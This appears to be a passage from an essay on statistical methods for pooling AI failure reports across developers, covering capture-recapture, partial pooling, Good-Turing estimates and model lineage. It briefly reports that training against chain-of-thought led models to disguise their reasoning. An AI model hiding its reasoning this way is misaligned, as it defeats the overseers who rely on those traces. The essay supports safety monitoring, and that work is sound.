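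A developer has to estimate the 60% detection rate. It could plant 50 known failures in its logs and count how many its staff find. If they found 30, the 95% interval for the rate would be 45% to 74%, and the corrected estimate could be anywhere from 46% to 75%. Planted failures may also be easier to spot than real ones.

The mistake with the graders shows the risk of treating a flaw as absent because nobody has reported it. Redwood Research's earlier post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* applauded OpenAI for seemingly having avoided the mistake, but OpenAI later disclosed that it had made the same one. An analyst who had recorded the flaw as "absent" at OpenAI, rather than "not found", would have been wrong.

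Analysts can also count failures under a mode they don't belong to. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* corrects for this with a statistical model that uses the share of labelled incidents that truly belong to a category and the share of true cases that the labelling finds. For weaknesses in how systems store and search text as numbers, only about 13% of the labelled incidents belonged. If there were 100 such labels and the labelling found half the true cases, the corrected count would be 100 × 0.13/0.5, or 26. The corrected counts were so uncertain that most of the 20 categories had plausible ranks spanning ten or more places.

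### Borrowing information from other developers

A small developer's systems may be used too little for it to estimate its own failure rate, but the pool's average may not fit it either. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) deals with the same problem for about a hundred hard drive models, whose failure rates differ by more than a factor of ten. The study favors partial pooling, which gives each drive model a rate between the one its own record suggests and the one expected from similar models. The alternatives are complete pooling, which gives every model the same rate, and no pooling, which estimates each rate separately.

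This is a hierarchical Bayesian model, meaning that it estimates each member's rate and how much the members differ at the same time. Applied to AI developers, a simple version of the calculation is

estimated rate ÷ average rate = (a + D) / (a + M)

Here D is the number of failures a developer had and M is the number it would have had at the average rate. The parameter a measures how similar the developers' true failure rates are. If a is 4, those rates typically differ from the average by about 50%, and if a is larger, they differ less.

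Suppose the average is two failures per million conversations and a is 4.

| | Large developer | Small developer | Small developer without failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 50 million | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Expected failures (M) | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Actual failures (D) | 150 | 3 | 0 |
| Own rate per million | 3.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Partially pooled rate per million | 2.96 | 2.8 | 1.6 |

The large developer's estimate barely moves because it has plenty of data. The estimate for the small developer with three failures moves most of the way to the average, which is reasonable because an average developer of its size would have three or more failures about 8% of the time by chance. The developer with no failures gets an estimated rate somewhat below average, not zero.

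Partial pooling has worked well where there is enough data. In the hard-drive study, it predicted failures in later years far better than complete pooling, and *Beyond Empirical Bayes* also found a large advantage for road crashes. Ma and colleagues note that the NRC's 1998 guidelines listed a hierarchical model for alpha factors as one way to describe how nuclear plants differ, although the NRC's analysts used another method for the published priors.

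A hundred types of hard drive provide good evidence of how much types differ, but six developers provide very little evidence of how much developers differ, so the estimate of a depends on the analyst's assumptions. If a were 25, the rate for the small developer with three failures would be 2.2 per million, and if a were 1, it would be 4.0. The large developer's rate would stay between 2.8 and 3.0. The pool should publish the range for each developer, because a single figure could make a small, dangerous developer look ordinary.

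Another option is to borrow data only from similar developers. *Monitoring Adverse Events Through Bayesian Nonparametric Clustering Across Studies* (2025) does this for the side effects of medical treatments by sorting groups of patients into clusters and pooling the rates within each cluster. An AI pool could cluster developers by training method or base model. But six developers might form three clusters of two, leaving each developer with only one other to borrow data from.

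### Estimating what nobody recorded

Capture-recapture is a method for estimating how many items are missing from every list. Biologists use it to count animals they can't see all at once. Suppose two teams at one developer independently search the same logs for failures. One team finds 60, the other finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's failures, so if it finds failures in general at that rate, its 50 must be about half of the total:

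60 × 50 / 30 = 100

The teams have found 80 different failures between them, so about 20 are still missing.

This works only if a failure that one team finds is no more likely than any other to be found by the second team. Suppose there are 50 obvious failures, which each team finds 90% of the time, and 50 subtle ones, which each team finds 10% of the time. On average, each team will find 50 failures, and 41 will be on both lists. The formula gives a total of 61. Since the teams have found 59 different failures, they will conclude that they missed about two, when they actually missed 41. The same problem undermines software written by separate teams, because what is hard for one team is usually hard for the other.

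*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested the method on AI agents. The experiment replayed recorded agent sessions and shut down the logging software for part of each run, while a separate ledger kept the true number of actions. Theodoro estimated the total from the two surviving logs and a record of the environment's final state. The 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, though Theodoro excluded another 23 runs for technical reasons. A similar estimate from the logs alone succeeded in only 10 of the 277 runs, because both logs had lost records in the same outage.

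The method can also fail in ways that analysts can't detect from the estimate itself. In one set of simulations, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the final state could not show. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time but was barely wider than before. Theodoro therefore recommends checking how the records are produced.

A pool of AI incidents would need sources that miss different incidents, such as an automated search of logs and a survey of customers. Public incident databases would be a poor choice because they rely mostly on news coverage, so their overlap could at best help estimate how many newsworthy incidents they had all missed.

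Separating different kinds of failure also helps. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses several reporting systems to estimate the number of unrecorded incidents within separate categories, and also estimates the number of deaths. An analysis of pooled AI incidents could likewise treat severe and minor failures separately, because a customer is far more likely to report a lost database than a lost file.

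Capture-recapture treats every absence from a list as an oversight, so analysts should not use the six developers as the lists. A developer missing from a mode's record may have overlooked the flaw, or its systems may not have it. Each developer would instead need to search its own systems at least twice, using teams that don't share their findings.

### Failure modes still to be discovered

Analysts can estimate how often new failure modes will turn up without estimating the total number of modes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes the Good-Turing estimator, which uses the share of observations whose type has appeared exactly once. If a developer investigates 200 failures and 12 of them belong to modes it has seen only once, the chance that the next failure belongs to a new mode is about 12/200, or 6%.

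That 6% could come from three undiscovered modes or three thousand very rare ones. The estimate can also be far off in a small sample. A formula in the same paper bounds the error, with 95% confidence, at 36 percentage points for 200 failures, which is too loose to be useful, and at about five points for 10,000. The actual error will usually be smaller. Both the estimate and the bound assume that the failures are independent draws from a fixed mix, which is a poor assumption if a developer releases a new model while the failures are being collected.

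*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes, more optimistically, that the number of modes found within one type of application grows only with the logarithm of the number of failures observed. If so, going from 100 failures to 10,000 would only double the number of modes found. However, the paper acknowledges that nobody has done the necessary test, which is to take samples of different sizes from the same set of failures and count the modes in each. A pool could easily do this with its own records.

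### When no failure has appeared

A developer that has never seen a certain failure in n trials can still put an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, using the rule applied earlier to pumps. If six developers have each run 100,000 tasks without the failure, each can rule out a rate above 3 in 100,000. Pooling their 600,000 tasks lowers the limit on their average rate to 0.5 in 100,000. But if only one of them has the flaw, its own rate could still be 3 in 100,000, so pooling tightens the limit for each developer only if their systems are alike.

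The trials must also be independent. A thousand slightly reworded versions of one request provide much less evidence than a thousand different requests, because a model that handles one version safely will probably handle the others too.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that passing a safety test can be weak evidence about rare failures. AdvBench, a public safety test, has 520 prompts, so a model that passes them all could still fail about 0.6% of the time. Suppose an analyst thinks a model is equally likely to fail once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. After 520 prompts without a failure, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 44%.

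A test aimed at a particular flaw can be much more informative than an ordinary prompt. If a test makes a flawed model fail 90% of the time and a sound one fail 10% of the time, then by Kaur's calculation, passing it once is as informative as passing about 4,400 ordinary prompts in the previous example. Developers should therefore share the conditions that trigger a failure as well as a description of it. A test that makes every model fail doesn't help, because it can't distinguish flawed models from sound ones.

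The number of developers limits the estimate more than the number of prompts does. If one developer finds a flaw and five others search for it without success, the result is compatible with up to 45% of similar developers having the flaw, even if the searches were perfect. (This uses the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/5), because the 3/n approximation is inaccurate for such a small n.) If each search had a 60% chance of success, the limit would be 75%. Five clean searches are therefore reassuring for those five developers but only weak evidence about a seventh.

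### Models that keep changing

Analysts can't simply add up the exposure of several versions of a model. In the self-harm estimates by Mengesha and colleagues, for example, the 2025 average of about 33% isn't close to any of the three rates it combines for ChatGPT's default model: 60% until July, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

Starting again with each version avoids this problem but wastes data, since a new version often keeps much of the old one's behaviour. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) offers a compromise for driverless cars. Its hierarchical model includes separate effects on the crash rate for each software version, each city, and each combination of the two. An AI pool could replace the cities with developers or types of customer. The driverless-car model also treats any two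 versions as equally similar, which an AI pool would need to change, because a model released in June probably has more in common with the one from March than with one from two years earlier.

A simpler method is to give old data less weight. Suppose the old version had 20 failures in 10 million conversations and the new one has had none in 500,000. If analysts give the old data a tenth of its full weight, it counts as two failures in 1 million conversations. The combined estimate is then 2/1.5, or about 1.3 failures per million conversations, compared with 1.9 if they weight all the data equally and zero if they ignore the old version. Analysts have to choose the weight by judgement, much as the nuclear analysts chose a 15-year window. The choice should depend on what changed between versions. A new safety filter might justify a small reduction in weight for a flaw in the model's reasoning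 and a large one for a flaw the filter was built to stop.

### Models that derive from one another

If one developer trains its model on another's outputs, a flaw they share may have arisen only once. Suppose that in the pool of six, developer F built its model from developer A's, and that five of the 18 shared modes were found only at A and F. If analysts count the two as one lineage, the share of modes found in more than one lineage falls from 45% to 33% (13 of 40). The lower figure is better for judging whether a flaw comes from a common training method. A customer who uses F's model to check A's should still treat them as two systems, because the customer needs to know how often both fail.

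The same problem can occur within a company. Redwood Research warns that if developers use models affected by the grading mistake to start training later ones, the later models could partly inherit the disguised reasoning. Five affected models in a row would then be evidence of only one mistake.

Analysts will often not know which base model an AI system was built on. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents and what companies disclosed about them, links each incident to the provider and the user of the AI system, but not to the company that made an underlying general-purpose model. This didn't affect its results on disclosure, but it would matter a great deal in a study of shared failure modes, because one flawed base model could look like separate flaws at every company that built on it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* adopts the rule that "unknown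 is not independent". Analysts who pool incidents should likewise not count models as independent when developers won't disclose the models' origins.

### Searches prompted by another developer

Once one developer reports a flaw, the others will look for it. This is one of the main benefits of a pool, but it changes the statistics. Suppose developers A and B both have the same 50 flaws, and each finds 60% of them when searching independently. On average, each finds 30, with 18 in common, and capture-recapture correctly estimates a total of 50, including the eight that both developers missed.

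Now suppose A shares its 30 findings first. B knows what to look for and finds 95% of those, along with 60% of the other 20. B's list has 40.5 flaws on average, of which 28.5 are also on A's list. The developers have still missed eight, but capture-recapture estimates a total of 42.6, which implies that they have missed fewer than one. Capture-recapture therefore makes the developers' catalogue look more complete as they get better at warning each other.

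Searches prompted by another developer's report are still the best evidence of whether a known flaw is present elsewhere, because they miss less. Each finding's record should therefore state whether such a report prompted the search. Analysts can then use only the unprompted findings to estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered, and all of the searches to estimate how widely a known flaw is shared.

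Each developer could also run a standard test for every flaw in the pool, including flaws that other developers found. Testing six developers for 40 flaws would take 240 tests, but the pool already has 75 positive findings, so 165 tests would remain. Their results would replace most of the guesswork about how many developers have each flaw.
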